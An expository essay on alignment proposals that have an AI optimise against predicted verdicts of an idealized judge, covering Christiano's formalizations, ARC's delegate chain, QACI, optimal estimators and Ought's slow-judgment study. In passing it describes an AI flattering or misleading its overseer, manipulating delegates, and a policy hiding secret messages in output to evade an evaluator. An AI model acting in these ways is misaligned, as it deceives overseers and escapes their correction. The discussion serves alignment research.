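# Optimising against predicted verdicts of an evaluator too expensive to run

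## A judge that is defined but never run

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. One of its oldest difficulties is that nobody can write down what people want precisely enough for a machine to pursue it. Some researchers propose that designers instead describe a process of judgment, such as one person thinking for centuries with every tool she could ask for, and build an AI that does what this process would approve. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity.

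The process in such a proposal is an idealized judge. Its description may be loose or completely exact, but nobody ever runs the process. Some versions would require a person to live for centuries, and the more exact ones would require computers that nobody could build. The AI instead predicts what the judge would conclude about each action it could take, and chooses the action with the best predicted verdict. How well this works depends on where the predictions are wrong and how those errors affect which action the AI chooses.

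### Verdict, estimate and error

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the result of a fully specified computation that one has not run. For example, a shopper might have a supermarket receipt with two hundred legible prices and the total torn off. The prices determine the total exactly, and anyone with a calculator could find it in ten minutes. If she only skims the column and guesses £340, she is still unsure. More facts about the shop would not help her, because she already has every price and only needs to add them up. Uncertainty about tomorrow's weather is different, because the forecaster lacks data as well as calculation.

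An idealized judge is like this sum, except that it is enormously long and its result is a score. Write a for an option open to the AI, such as an action or a plan. The verdict, V(a), is the score that the judge would give to a if somebody ran the judge. The estimate, S(a), is the AI's own prediction of that score. The error is the difference between them:

e(a) = S(a) − V(a)

If the receipt really comes to £312, the shopper's error is +£28. This is an upward error, meaning that her estimate is too high.

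An optimiser searches through options for one with a high estimate. The shopper becomes an optimiser if she is given a hundred torn receipts and offered a prize that grows with the total of the one she hands in. She glances at each and hands in the one whose total she guesses is highest. She can only choose by her guess, S, although the prize depends on the actual total, V.

A careful reasoner would average all the values that the calculation might turn out to have, weighting each by its probability, rather than rely on a single guess. Statisticians call this average the expected value and write it E[V(a)]. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher responsible for much of this line of work, has the AI take the action with the highest expected score, where the score is how good Christiano would judge the action to be "after an idealized process of reflection".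 Much depends on his further claim that an AI which is unsure what the reflection would conclude will behave sensibly in light of its uncertainty.

The error e(a) measures how far the AI's prediction is from the judge's verdict, and the verdict itself can be bad. If the judge would approve of something terrible and the AI predicts this correctly, e(a) is zero but the outcome is still terrible. Many objections to idealized judges concern V in this way, but the problem with optimising against predictions concerns e and would remain even if the judge were perfectly wise.

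### Why choose a judge that nobody can run

An AI whose score depends on a living overseer's approval can raise the score by doing good work, but it can also flatter her, frighten her or mislead her about what it has done. These manipulations would not work on a judge who exists only in a definition, because the result of the calculation is already settled and no event in the world can change it. Leake relies on this property in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*. The AI in that plan optimises against a deterministic program that ignores all input, so it cannot hijack the program's true result.

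The other attraction of a hypothetical judge is that it can have a thousand years to decide, whereas real people have to decide this week, while tired and short of information. Christiano gave this as his main reason when he presented his first definition to readers of the forum LessWrong, in *formalizing value extrapolation*. He wrote that people who face a possible catastrophe should spend their effort on avoiding it and leave as much of the philosophy as they can to "someone on a more relaxed schedule".

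This protection is incomplete. Acts in the world cannot influence the judge, but an option can if the judge examines it. One critic of Christiano's work imagined a simulated overseer who reads a detailed description of each possible action and turns a dial to show approval. Some possible descriptions would persuade the overseer to approve anything, and a thorough enough search would find them. The overseer would really approve, but the approval would not show that the action was good. This is a defect in V rather than an estimation error, and its severity depends on the design, since some judges examine every option and others examine none.

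Because the judge is never run, the AI cannot influence it, but nobody can consult it either. The AI can only predict the verdict, and its prediction may be wrong because it depends on the AI's own evidence and methods. The AI will act on that prediction even when it is wrong.

### A simulated person and an unlimited computer

Christiano gave the first exact version of such a judge in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (April 2012). He claimed that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not claim to have solved the problem of controlling AI.

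The definition uses a mathematical model of a particular human brain and a computer with no limits on speed or memory. It picks out the brain model by a brute-force search for one that accounts for a set of brain-imaging data. The computer is the easier of the two to define. Christiano pointed out in *formalizing value extrapolation* that either the textbook description of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, or a formal description of the programming language Python with unlimited memory would do.

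The simulated person sits down at this computer and stays as long as she likes. Christiano expected her to make herself a pleasant place to work early on. She might then create a community of colleagues from copies of herself or people she finds in simulations of Earth-like worlds. Together they work out what ought to happen. The process ends by returning a single number, and the AI's goal is to make that number high.

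An AI can affect the number even though the calculation has no inputs, because the simulated people have unlimited computing power and may use it to simulate the AI. They can then see what it does and set the number accordingly. So V(a) is the number the process would return if the AI did a. The AI has to predict how a person with unlimited resources would score its conduct after deliberating for an unlimited time.

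This link worried one of the forum's readers. If the simulated people watch the AI, its choices can influence them, and it might steer them towards a goal that is easy to satisfy. Another reader answered that the AI cannot influence a program that takes no input and does not run the AI inside itself. The simulated researchers should therefore work in isolation at first, and let the AI into the simulation only once they understand enough to do so safely. The isolation can't be permanent, because they guide the AI by scoring its actions.

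Other readers questioned the judge's character. A person shut in a box for a hundred years to answer a moral question might go mad or answer out of spite. She might spend eternity enjoying herself and never answer, or decide that her own interests matter more than those of the people outside. Christiano thought the comfortable surroundings would prevent resentment, but he added that anyone who found herself next to an infinitely powerful computer would soon realise she was living in a hypothetical, which might change her views on how much hypothetical people matter. He agreed that nobody should run an AI with these values. He defended the definition because it is precise enough for critics to say exactly what is wrong with it.

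One reader assumed the scheme required a supercomputer and could not see why anyone with so much computing power would use it this way. The reply in the thread, now the standard one, was that a designer can write the goal into an AI that starts out on weak hardware, because following the utility function that program X would eventually output "doesn't require the AI to run program X", only to reason about what X would probably output. Christiano argued similarly that people can think about what this process would conclude, so an AI as clever as people can too, perhaps by noticing that it can watch them or ask them. He admitted having doubts about this. The whole proposal therefore depends on S(a) and on whether anyone can estimate such verdicts at all.

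### Approval of actions

In 2014 Christiano proposed a judge with a much smaller role. In his example, an AI called Arthur estimates the rating that its human overseer, Hugh, would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls such an agent approval-directed. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* he writes the rule using V, as above, where V(a) is how good the AI's human operator would think action a was after reflecting on it.

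The judge is Hugh after some thought, and he rates one action, say between 0 and 1. Arthur has to predict that rating. Hugh rates actions rather than whole futures of the universe, which is the change from the 2012 definition. Christiano argues that people would have to learn things humanity does not know and become "radically different and wiser people" to evaluate a future that spans billions of years. Hugh needs to know only what the AI knows to evaluate an action well enough to guide the AI.

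Christiano illustrates this with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Hugh could find out which one given enough time, but Arthur has to choose now, on the evidence it has. For Arthur to choose well, Hugh only needs to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond given Arthur's evidence and thinking time. Further reflection by Hugh would not help Arthur choose, because Arthur could not have predicted its result.

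The exact scale of Hugh's ratings matters because Arthur maximises their expected value. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, against 0.01 for the long way round, because driving across is best unless the bridge collapses. Arthur therefore takes a 1% risk of disaster to save a few minutes. Now suppose that Hugh would rate a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0, and the detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge would collapse, because the detour adds only a few minutes. The crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour. Hugh has the same opinion about which action is best in both cases. A judge whose verdict an AI will predict under uncertainty therefore has to express how much worse one option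 is than another, not just which is better.

Hugh's verdict is also easier to predict if he deliberates for only a few hours, because his thinking stays close to ordinary life. After a million years he might, for example, stop caring about the real world or become convinced that he lives in a simulation. Christiano regards this as a severe problem for his 2012 definition and a much milder one for approval. The drawback of a short deliberation is that it lowers the quality of Arthur's actions. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to Arthur and, as far as Arthur can tell, would look good to Hugh, so the weaker of the two sets the limit. Christiano proposes starting with a modest overseer and a modest AI and strengthening both together, with each overseer approving the step to the next.

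### A chain of delegates

By 2021 Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) was working on a different problem: how to get an AI to report truthfully what it knows, even where the cameras would show something false. An appendix to ARC's report on this problem, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, assumes a solution and uses it to define a goal for a powerful AI.

Even a perfectly truthful AI would not solve the problem of values. People could ask it plain questions about what will happen, but they could not usefully ask how good the distant future will be, because the answer may depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. The report gives the example of an alien form of life that may or may not matter morally. People can, however, judge their own near future, such as whether they would rather be the version of themselves who had dinner tomorrow or the version who went without.

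The appendix builds a judge out of many such small judgments:

1. The AI considers various actions, and each leads to a possible world. From all the people in all of these worlds, a person today picks the one she would most like to hand her decisions to. Usually this will be a near-future version of herself, for example herself tomorrow if the AI locks the door tonight. Call this delegate H₁.
2. H₁ picks a favourite delegate in the same way, H₂. Since H₁ lives in the future, nobody can ask her, and the AI has to predict her choice.
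3. H₂ picks H₃, and the process goes on for a long time. If all goes well, each delegate is a little wiser than the last.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the final delegate, H_limit, would like most.

The judge, H_limit, outputs how much it likes an action. The AI has to predict a long series of choices, and it can identify the person making each choice only from its previous prediction. The report does not expect an AI to predict in detail what distant people will think, but argues that coarse predictions would be enough, since nearly any delegate will want people to have stayed safe and kept enough influence to act on their conclusions. An AI that competes for power already has to reason about chains of future copies of itself, which the report regards as much the same kind of reasoning. Small mistakes by the delegates may add up along the chain. The report treats this risk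 as unavoidable because ordinary human life is also a succession of people choosing who they will be tomorrow.

When a reader asked what had been wrong with the 2012 definition, Christiano's main reason was that an AI capable of acquiring power might still be unable to reason about such abstract mathematics. The new version replaces the mathematics with questions that such an AI should find easy, about people much like those alive now and about the future it is already planning for. His lesser reason was that the simulated people in the 2012 definition lived in circumstances so unlike real ones that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones.

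This gain in predictability comes with less protection, because delegates who live in the real world are open to real influence, a problem the report discusses at length. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants the world full of paperclips shows a delegate a ten-second advertisement, and five years later the delegate sincerely concludes that paperclips are wonderful. She cannot detect the manipulation, either beforehand or afterwards. The report proposes comparing her with all the versions of herself who saw some other advertisement. Beforehand she had no reason to prefer one advertisement to another, and nearly all of these versions think the paperclip world is a bad one, so their view prevails over hers.

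The same method fails if the normal case is in the minority. For example, if most possible atmospheres slowly drove people mad, a majority vote among possible selves would favour madness, and the AI would need some further reason to trust people who breathe the usual mixture. To stop the AI from manipulating people into contentment, the report proposes that each world be evaluated by someone outside it. The authors call all this unfinished. Since 2012, Christiano had moved the judge closer to the real world, where an AI can predict it better, but he then had to deliberately restore some of the isolation that the purely mathematical judge had automatically.

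### A question that nobody asked

The question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, is defined in pure mathematics, though its judge is a real person. Leake and Persson, of the research group Orthogonal, wrote out the formal version in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*.

In outline, a computer holds a file, and a person reads it at a certain moment and leaves an answer some time later. The mathematics refers to the answer the person would have given if the file had contained something else, such as a request to return a good scoring of actions. The "interval" in the name is the time between question and answer.

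Most of the formalism specifies the file, the person and the world without using human language. The formula ranges over all universes that a computer could in principle generate from a simple starting state. It selects those that contain certain very large pieces of data, which the developers recorded to identify our own world. Within such a universe, it covers pairs of programs. One program splits the state of the world into the file and everything else, and the other puts the world back together with a different file of the same length. The formula gives more weight to pairs that are simple and quick to run, and less to those that change the rest of the world's history. It then follows events forward from the altered world to the answer, which carries a digital signature so that it can be identified.

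One interval is short, but the person's answer need not be final. The formula evaluates the answer as a mathematical expression, which can refer to the question-and-answer procedure again. So the person can write, in effect, "put these notes in front of me at the start of the interval and use what I say then". She can do this as many times as she likes, or set up a quite different process of reflection. The deliberation can therefore last any length of time without any one person having to think for more than one interval or spend years in confinement.

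The result is a function that scores every available action between 0 and 1. Several universes and several ways of locating the file fit the data, so the formula combines the resulting functions, in the simplest version by taking a weighted average. The AI receives this formula, which no computer could evaluate, and makes its best guess at an action that would score high. Leake imagines the AI acting only once, for example by issuing a single computer command, and then halting. That command would most likely build a better AI.

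Here the person never has to look at the actions. She writes a rule for scoring them, and an action that would brainwash its reader can't do so unless the rule sends it to somebody to inspect. A bad rule would still do harm.

QACI also separates two kinds of uncertainty. The formula accounts for uncertainty about which universe we live in by giving each candidate universe a weight. Leake leaves logical uncertainty, which here means uncertainty about what the formula evaluates to, entirely to the AI. The verdict V(a) is therefore one definite number for each action, however many universes the formula covers, and e(a) arises entirely because the AI does not carry out a calculation it has been given.

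### How much of the judge anyone can run

These judges differ in how far anyone could carry them out, and this decides whether anybody can ever check an estimate against a verdict.

Christiano's preferred form of approval-direction uses a judge that takes substantial resources to run but is sometimes available. In *Abstract approval-direction* he suggests that people actually carry out the reflection for a sample of cases, perhaps over a week and with help from existing AI systems, and that the AI learns from the results. He grants that it is unclear whether a week would leave anyone well enough informed. The developers then have both S(a) and V(a) for every case in the sample, so they can measure the error and train the AI to reduce it. But they lose some of the protection, because the AI's proposals can mislead a person who looks at them.

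Other judges can be run only in part. ARC's chain starts with people who will be alive tomorrow, so one can ask them whether the AI predicted their choices correctly, but nobody can ask the thousandth delegate. Similarly, a Hugh who would need fifty years to reach a verdict can report his opinion after an afternoon. These partial runs give evidence about the beginning of a deliberation rather than the verdict at its end.

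In the remaining case, which includes the unlimited computer of 2012 and the altered past of QACI, nobody can run the judge at all. No machine has infinite memory, and nobody can go back and give the person a different file. One reader of the 2012 proposal suggested that an AI might seize all the matter it could get to compute as much of the answer as possible, but even that would yield only part of it. Nobody has seen such a judge's V(a) for any option, so the AI has no worked examples to learn from, and its makers have no record of its past errors to help them guess at future ones.

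This section covers judges that people can run only in part or not at all. With either kind, an AI may choose the option with the highest estimated verdict and never learn the actual verdict.

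## Whether a verdict that is never computed can be estimated

An estimate of a verdict is useful only if it tends to be higher for good options than for bad ones. An AI could assign 0.5 to every option, but that would not help it choose between them. To do better, it needs information about a calculation that nobody has run. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, argued in an online exchange with Christiano that his 2012 judge probably provides no such information. Christiano accepted much of her argument but thought an AI could pursue the verdict anyway.

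Kosoy and Christiano disagreed about the AI's goal before they reached the mathematics. Kosoy worried that exactly predicting a very long deliberation might be infeasible, and that nobody could then say what counts as a valid approximation without specifying the goal in some other way. Christiano also assumed that exact prediction was infeasible, but he thought his rule of maximising the expected verdict already dealt with this problem. The rule leaves open what an expected verdict is when the uncertainty is logical, and whether anyone can build a program that finds it.

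### The best estimate a limited computer can make

Suppose somebody multiplies two large primes to get a 600-digit number and asks whether the smaller prime ends in a 3. The question has a definite answer, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it from the number alone. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often, so a sensible estimate of the probability is 1/4.

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, gave numbers of this kind a precise meaning as expected values under logical uncertainty. To define them, fix a way of drawing questions x at random, write f(x) for the correct answer as a number, and measure an estimator S by its average squared error:

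average over x of (S(x) − f(x))²

A predictor is optimal if it is efficient and no other efficient program has a noticeably lower average error as the questions get longer. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. In the example with primes, always answering 1/4 is optimal as far as anyone knows, even though it is never close to the correct answer, which is always 0 or 1.

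The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research group, hoped that such estimators could stand in for mathematical objects that are infeasible to compute. But MIRI's *New paper* (2016) lists several obstacles. Some problems have no optimal estimator, for instance because several estimators are incomparable and none improves on all of them. Other problems may have an optimal estimator that nobody knows how to construct. To get around this, Kosoy often assumes that the program receives an advice string, which is extra information that depends on the question's length but not its content. MIRI compares this to a program with infinitely long source code. Practical optimal estimators that need no advice are known only in very special cases.

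*Logical predictors cannot dominate their own complexity class* proves that a predictor cannot in general do at least as well as every other predictor with the same order of running time. For any predictor, one can build a sequence of bits in which each bit is the one the predictor rates less likely. After n bits, the predictor has given the true sequence a probability of at most 1 in 2ⁿ. A second predictor that runs the first and always predicts the bit it rates less likely gets every bit right and takes hardly any longer. Anyone who claims that an estimator is the best possible therefore has to specify which other estimators it beats and on which questions.

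### Questions that come with their answers

The person who made the 600-digit number knows the answer because she chose the primes first. She can produce millions of such questions with their answers, although she could not answer the same question about a number someone else made. Kosoy calls a problem like this generatable, meaning that someone can sample pairs of questions and correct answers with little computation, even if answering a given question is hard.

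The formal definition in *Predictor schemes with logarithmic advice* uses two programs that read the same string of random bits. One turns the string into a question x, and the other turns it into a number. The average of this number over all the strings that lead to x is f(x). For a yes-or-no problem, the string works like a proof of the answer. Here the string would contain the two primes, so anyone who sees it can check which prime is smaller and how that prime ends.

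Generatable problems matter because they have optimal predictors that need no advice. The same post contains a general algorithm, Λ, that becomes an optimal predictor for any such problem once it has access to the two programs. Kosoy describes Λ as a primitive form of universal supervised learning, in which a system trains on many examples with correct answers. *Predictor schemes with logarithmic advice* attributes the predictor's remaining uncertainty to the gap between the resources it has and those needed to solve the problem.

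### Kosoy's case against the simulated judge

Her argument assumes that designers can feasibly build an AI for a goal only if the goal belongs to a suitable class of functions. The AI must be able to predict the goal efficiently, but it need not compute it.

She also notes that every function has an optimal predictor if we ignore the resources needed to obtain advice. In general, however, obtaining the advice takes as many resources as computing the function. An AI with the right advice could exist, but its builders lack the resources to find that advice. Letting the AI improve itself doesn't help, because the advice would still have to be found.

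Generatable problems have predictors that need no advice, and Kosoy infers from this that any feasible goal must belong to a similar class. This inference is the weakest step in her argument, because other problems may have such predictors too. She called her restriction on goals a working hypothesis and allowed that a larger class might work.

Finally, Kosoy applied this to Christiano's judge. To the AI, the simulated person and her unlimited computer are an arbitrary program that outputs a goal after an enormous number of steps, T. Nobody can choose a verdict first and then build a deliberation that reaches it, as one can choose the primes first. If an optimal predictor without advice existed for every problem solvable in exponential time, the computation required would depend only on the logarithm of T, which might be manageable. If T were 2 to the power of 1,000, its base-2 logarithm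 would be 1,000. Kosoy thought such a predictor unlikely to exist. A predictor for a smaller class of problems might work if the simulation had a known structure to exploit, but she saw none in Christiano's construction.

Even membership in the right class might not be enough. These classes describe how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, so they ignore any fixed amount of computation, however large. Kosoy pointed out that an AI could therefore have a goal with excellent theoretical properties and still take impossibly long to develop from a simple starting program into anything useful.

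### Whether anyone can make the practice cases

Kosoy proposed replacing the simulated deliberation with a goal that the AI infers from human behaviour. Designers would pick a goal at random, create an artificial agent that pursues it imperfectly in an artificial world, and record what the agent does. The AI would then try to infer the goal from the record, and the designers would know the right answer because they picked it. After practising on many such cases, the AI would apply the same method to people.

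Christiano doubted that anyone could produce suitable cases, because the artificial agents and worlds would have to be about as complex as people in the real world. He expected designers to have powerful AI, and to need it aligned, well before they could simulate anything vaguely human-like. Kosoy replied that the artificial people need only be as complex as the AI's own model of people. Christiano thought they would have to be more complex than that, because an AI may recognise abilities that it does not have. It can see that people solve Sudoku puzzles without knowing how to solve one in a human way, so it could tell an artificial person who could not solve them from a real one.

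She answered that a simulation can cheat by creating the solution before the puzzle and giving the artificial person access to it. Christiano agreed that some problems permit this but not that all do. For example, a random set of logical conditions, which some assignment of true and false values may or may not satisfy, looks different from a set built around a chosen solution. Kosoy objected that it is unclear how to tell whether a machine can solve random sets, because some of them have no solution. Christiano suggested drawing a thousand sets, each with a two-thirds chance of being solvable, and asking the machine to solve at least 500. About 667 would be solvable, so a machine that can solve such sets would almost never miss the target, and its solutions are easy to check.

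Kosoy hoped to obtain known verdicts for cases realistic enough to learn from, but Christiano believed this would fail on exactly the cases that matter. He said that arguments about optimal prediction "have no teeth" in practice unless the AI can train on examples as complex as the real case.

### A judge who dislikes hidden messages

Christiano also argued that even an optimal predictor might not be good enough. In his example, the judge is very unhappy if the AI's output contains a secret message disguised as random data. Suppose the AI has to supply a long string of random digits, and the judge gives 1 to a string without a message and 0 to a string that conceals one. With good encryption, no efficient test can tell the two apart without the key. This assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most cryptography rests on the same assumption, and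 computer scientists have found that if it were false, strong general learning algorithms would be possible.

Suppose, for example, that 1 in 100 strings in the training data conceals a message. The best efficient estimate is then 0.99 for every string. This estimate is correct on average, with an average squared error of about 0.01.

The designers then use these estimates to train a policy, the program that decides what the AI outputs. A policy that sends a secret message every time always gets an estimate of 0.99, as an honest one does. The verdict on its strings is always 0, so each estimate is 0.99 too high. Someone who could read the policy's program might see at once what it does, but the predictor's only input is the digits. Training on the predictor's scores therefore does not discourage the dishonest policy.

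Christiano found the example a little unsatisfying, because hiding a message takes more work than producing random digits, and there is no obvious reason for training that rewards both equally to produce the harder one. In another of his examples, the judge wants something new. The bad behaviour there is copying, which is easier than creating, but the judge needs only somewhat more computing power than the AI to catch it. He would have liked an example with the advantages of both.

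A commenter on Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a page about how an overseer can judge an AI's work, points out that a solved Sudoku is its own proof of correctness. If a string of digits hides a message, the key that decodes it can be a short proof that the string is bad, but there is no short proof that a string is good. The commenter therefore asks how an overseer could obtain the arguments against an output. The page considers rewarding the AI for producing its digits in a provably random way, which might work here but doesn't seem to extend to very different problems.

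Kosoy conceded the point about training. A designer who can only sample options with their verdicts cannot score a new option that the policy invents. She proposed a stronger condition, "sequentially generatable", which requires that someone can create a situation, let the AI choose any action, and then estimate that action's score. The person who multiplied the primes can do this because they can mark any answer. Kosoy hoped that her own scheme would qualify, because the designers know the goal they gave each artificial agent. Christiano agreed that this condition would be enough, but he feared that even a complete description of the goal would not let anyone score an action efficiently. He gave hidden messages as an example.

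She then argued that an ordinary optimal predictor might suffice after all if the policy is deterministic, meaning it always does the same thing in the same situation. Suppose the predictor is optimal over a broad distribution of options that gives some weight to the output of every short, fast program. Suppose also that a search picks options with high estimates, but another policy actually does much better. Then the predictor must overestimate the search's choices or underestimate the other policy's. Either way, it makes a systematic error on options it was supposed to cover. Correcting that error would improve the predictor, which contradicts the assumption that it was optimal.

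A deterministic sender of secret messages would fail for a similar reason, because a predictor with enough compute to run the sender's program can recognise its output. A policy with a random secret key could still escape detection. Kosoy expected randomness to give a significant advantage only where the policy and the predictor are effectively opponents, and she considered Christiano's model of oversight such a case.

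If her argument holds, it bounds how far a search can exploit a predictor. But it applies only in the limit of large problems, and it relies on a search method that she called grossly inefficient in practice. It also needs an optimal predictor for the verdict over that wide range of options. Finding one for a judge that nobody can run was the original difficulty, and she could offer one only for generatable goals.

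### Pursuing a goal that nobody can compute

Christiano mainly replied that people already pursue abstractly defined goals. A person can aim to satisfy some elaborate process of reflection and still stay alive and gather resources as effectively as anyone else. He took this as evidence that an AI could do the same, regardless of what has been proved about predictors.

Kosoy denied that people can do this for goals in general. In her view, mathematicians learn to judge whether a statement is true from statements that have already been proved or refuted. She modelled this with a program that starts from the axioms and applies random rules of inference for a limited time. Each run yields a statement and whether it is provable or refutable, so the problem is generatable and has an optimal predictor. But this predictor is reliable only on statements that the program is fairly likely to reach,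 namely those with short proofs or refutations. It would do very poorly on arbitrary statements. If human intuition works the same way, success at guessing theorems is not evidence that people can guess the result of a million years of thought.

Christiano agreed that an optimal predictor for such a process is almost certainly out of reach, that no obvious method of supervised training would work either, and that one can probably learn little from short proofs about what the process would conclude. Even so, he thought a person could try to maximise the process's output "to the best of their abilities", and that this seemed good enough for aligning an AI's values. The AI has to do really well only at shorter-term tasks, such as gathering resources, where it can learn from results.

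Doing one's best is a much weaker requirement than optimal prediction, and Christiano's argument gives some reason to think that an AI could meet it. But the requirement sets no limit on the error e(a). An AI that is excellent at gathering resources but poor at predicting the judge might act very effectively on a mistaken estimate. Another participant in the discussion raised a similar worry about systems that predict people's plans. She argued that a very accurate predictor would be safe but a fairly accurate one might not be, because it might plan very well and be mediocre at working out which goal a person has. Its predictions could then look right in training and later serve the wrong goal.

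Christiano agreed that no known technique could give an AI this kind of abstract goal, and he considered the approach a fallback in case nobody found a method with more direct feedback.

### Guarantees in the limit

An AI could also run shorter calculations and learn from their results. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) studied this kind of learning in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. Their forecaster predicts the results of calculations that are too large to run and receives the results of smaller ones. Each result arrives after a delay, which can be arbitrarily long.

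When verdicts arrive after long delays, a lucky forecaster can keep a better average score than an ideal one. Suppose a thousand predictions all depend on one coin toss, whose result arrives only after the last prediction. The ideal forecaster says 1/2 each time, but a rival who always said "heads" may turn out to have been right a thousand times. If such batches repeat, each with a new toss and each far longer than all the earlier ones combined, the latest toss largely determines the average scores, and the ideal forecaster's average never catches up with the luckiest rival's. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no method can guarantee catching up in general. However, they give algorithms whose predictions converge to those of an ideal Bayesian forecaster, by scoring candidates only on selected predictions.

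Later in 2016, Garrabrant and others published logical induction, a theory of how beliefs about uncomputed results should improve over time. It treats beliefs as prices in a market. A contract pays $1 if a mathematical statement is true, and its price is the probability currently assigned to the statement. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss.

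This condition implies that the price of each statement converges over time, and that the price of anything provable approaches $1. If an efficient program lists one theorem a day, the market eventually prices each theorem near $1 on the day it appears, even if the proof would take far longer to find. For digits that look random to every efficient method, the market eventually prices each possible digit at about 10 cents.

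These properties all concern the long run. A trader who notices that the market has mispriced one verdict can make only a limited profit from it, and the definition forbids only unlimited profits. The market would still satisfy the definition if someone replaced its first million days of prices with nonsense. An AI that must choose an action this week relies on particular prices on a particular day, and the theory doesn't limit how wrong those can be. The price of a statement about V(a) eventually becomes correct, but possibly no sooner than someone could have run the judge.

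### Estimates from the structure of a calculation

Another way to estimate the result of a calculation is to reason about how the calculation works. Suppose a program puts each input through three tests, and each test alone passes half of all inputs. If nothing suggests that the tests are connected, a reasonable estimate is that 1/8 of inputs pass all three. If someone then notices that every input that passes the first test also passes the second, the estimate rises to 1/4. Researchers call this a heuristic argument. It doesn't require running the program or proving anything about the final figure. Unlike a proof, it can turn out to be wrong when someone points out a connection it missed.

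ARC, the group behind the chain of delegates, has a research plan that would estimate how often an AI model will cause a catastrophe. A failure that occurs on one input in a billion has only about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a million random tests, but an estimate based on the algorithms inside the model might reveal it. The plan includes a mathematically well-defined function that scores how good the model's outputs are. ARC allows this function to be slow and impractical, so an idealized judge could be used.

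The plan also requires the estimator to be robust against an adversary, and ARC says the benefits would follow if all the ingredients work as hoped. Heuristic arguments have a further problem when the judge thinks for centuries. Reasoning about structure works for the three tests because someone can read them and see how they are connected. A long deliberation may depend on ideas that appear only partway through, and a connection nobody has noticed could change the verdict completely.

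### Three standards for an estimate

The exchange between Kosoy and Christiano turns on three different things that people may mean when they call an estimate good.

An estimate is the best possible if no efficient method has a noticeably lower average error. Such an estimate can still be inaccurate. For example, the estimate of 1/4 for the hidden primes meets this standard but is always off by at least 0.25.

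An estimate is accurate on average if e(a) is usually small for options drawn in some stated way. The estimate of 0.99 for the random digits meets this standard because 99 out of 100 strings in the training data should receive a 1. This accuracy depends on both the estimate and the training data, so it can disappear when the options come from somewhere else.

An estimate is accurate on the options a search selects if e(a) is small for the option with the highest S(a). This can fail even when average accuracy is very high. Suppose one option in a million has an estimate of 1 and a verdict of 0, and every other option has an estimate that is below 1 and exactly right. The average squared error is one in a million, but a search through ten million random options will find about ten of the bad ones and choose one of them.

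## Predicting long deliberation from quick judgments

A designer can train a model to predict slow judgments by collecting examples of them, but each one takes a person a long time to make. The project page for *Predicting Slow Judgments*, by the research organisation Ought, gives five hours as a possible time for one careful judgment. The same person could make 600 thirty-second judgments in that time. The project therefore collected many quick judgments and fewer slow ones, and trained models on both to predict the slow ones.

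The project was concerned with idealized judges from the start. In the slides for a 2017 workshop talk, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Owain Evans imagined an approval-directed AI whose overseer thinks for, say, five days. An AI trained only on signals that are easy to collect, such as quick judgments or advertising revenue, might do well at first because these correlate with slow judgments, but he expected the signals and slow judgments to diverge eventually.

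### The 2018 study

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) gave volunteers three kinds of question. The first was a Fermi comparison, which asks whether one quantity is smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Volunteers had to work this out without looking anything up. For the second, they judged whether a statement about American politics was true, and they could search the web first. They answered both kinds with probabilities. The third asked researchers how useful particular machine-learning papers were for their own work. It came closest to a verdict based on someone's values, but too few volunteers took part and the study gives no results for it.

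Participants gave three judgments on each question they answered. On a Fermi comparison, they had 15 seconds for a fast answer, another 60 to revise it and another 180 to reach a slow one. For political statements, the successive periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, so even the slow judgments took at most eight minutes. The Fermi data included 18,577 judgments by 619 people on 2,379 questions, and the political data included 7,974 judgments by 594 people on 1,769 statements. Half of the participants in each task answered five questions or fewer.

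The researchers held back some slow judgments and tried to predict them from the rest of the data. To simulate a budget spent mostly on quick judgments, they repeated the test after deleting most of the slow ones from the training data. In the most extreme version, only 3% of the answers still had a slow judgment.

Two of the methods came from collaborative filtering, which film sites use to predict a customer's rating from other customers' ratings. Nearest neighbours uses similar patterns of answers, while singular value decomposition (SVD) describes each person and question with a few hidden numbers. Two neural networks also learned such numbers and predicted how a judgment would change over time, though one of them could predict only straight-line change. A Bayesian regression fitted a line to everyone's judgments of the same question and did not take into account who was answering. The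 table gives each method's average squared error on the slow judgments, where lower is better.

| Method | Statements, all slow judgments kept | Statements, 3% kept | Fermi, all kept | Fermi, 3% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.134 |
| SVD | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Neural network, straight line | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.141 |
| Neural network | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
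| Bayesian regression | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| The true answer, with certainty | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| People's average judgment, given the true answer | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

The best method had 10% less error than a constant guess of 50% on the statements and 29% less on the Fermi comparisons. When there were few slow judgments to learn from, the gains shrank to 7% and 19%. The neural networks barely beat the constant guess and sometimes did worse.

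The last two rows are for programs that had access to the correct answers. One predicted that everyone would give the correct answer with certainty, and it did far worse than the constant guess because people are often unsure or wrong. So an AI that knows the truth still has to work out what the judge would conclude.

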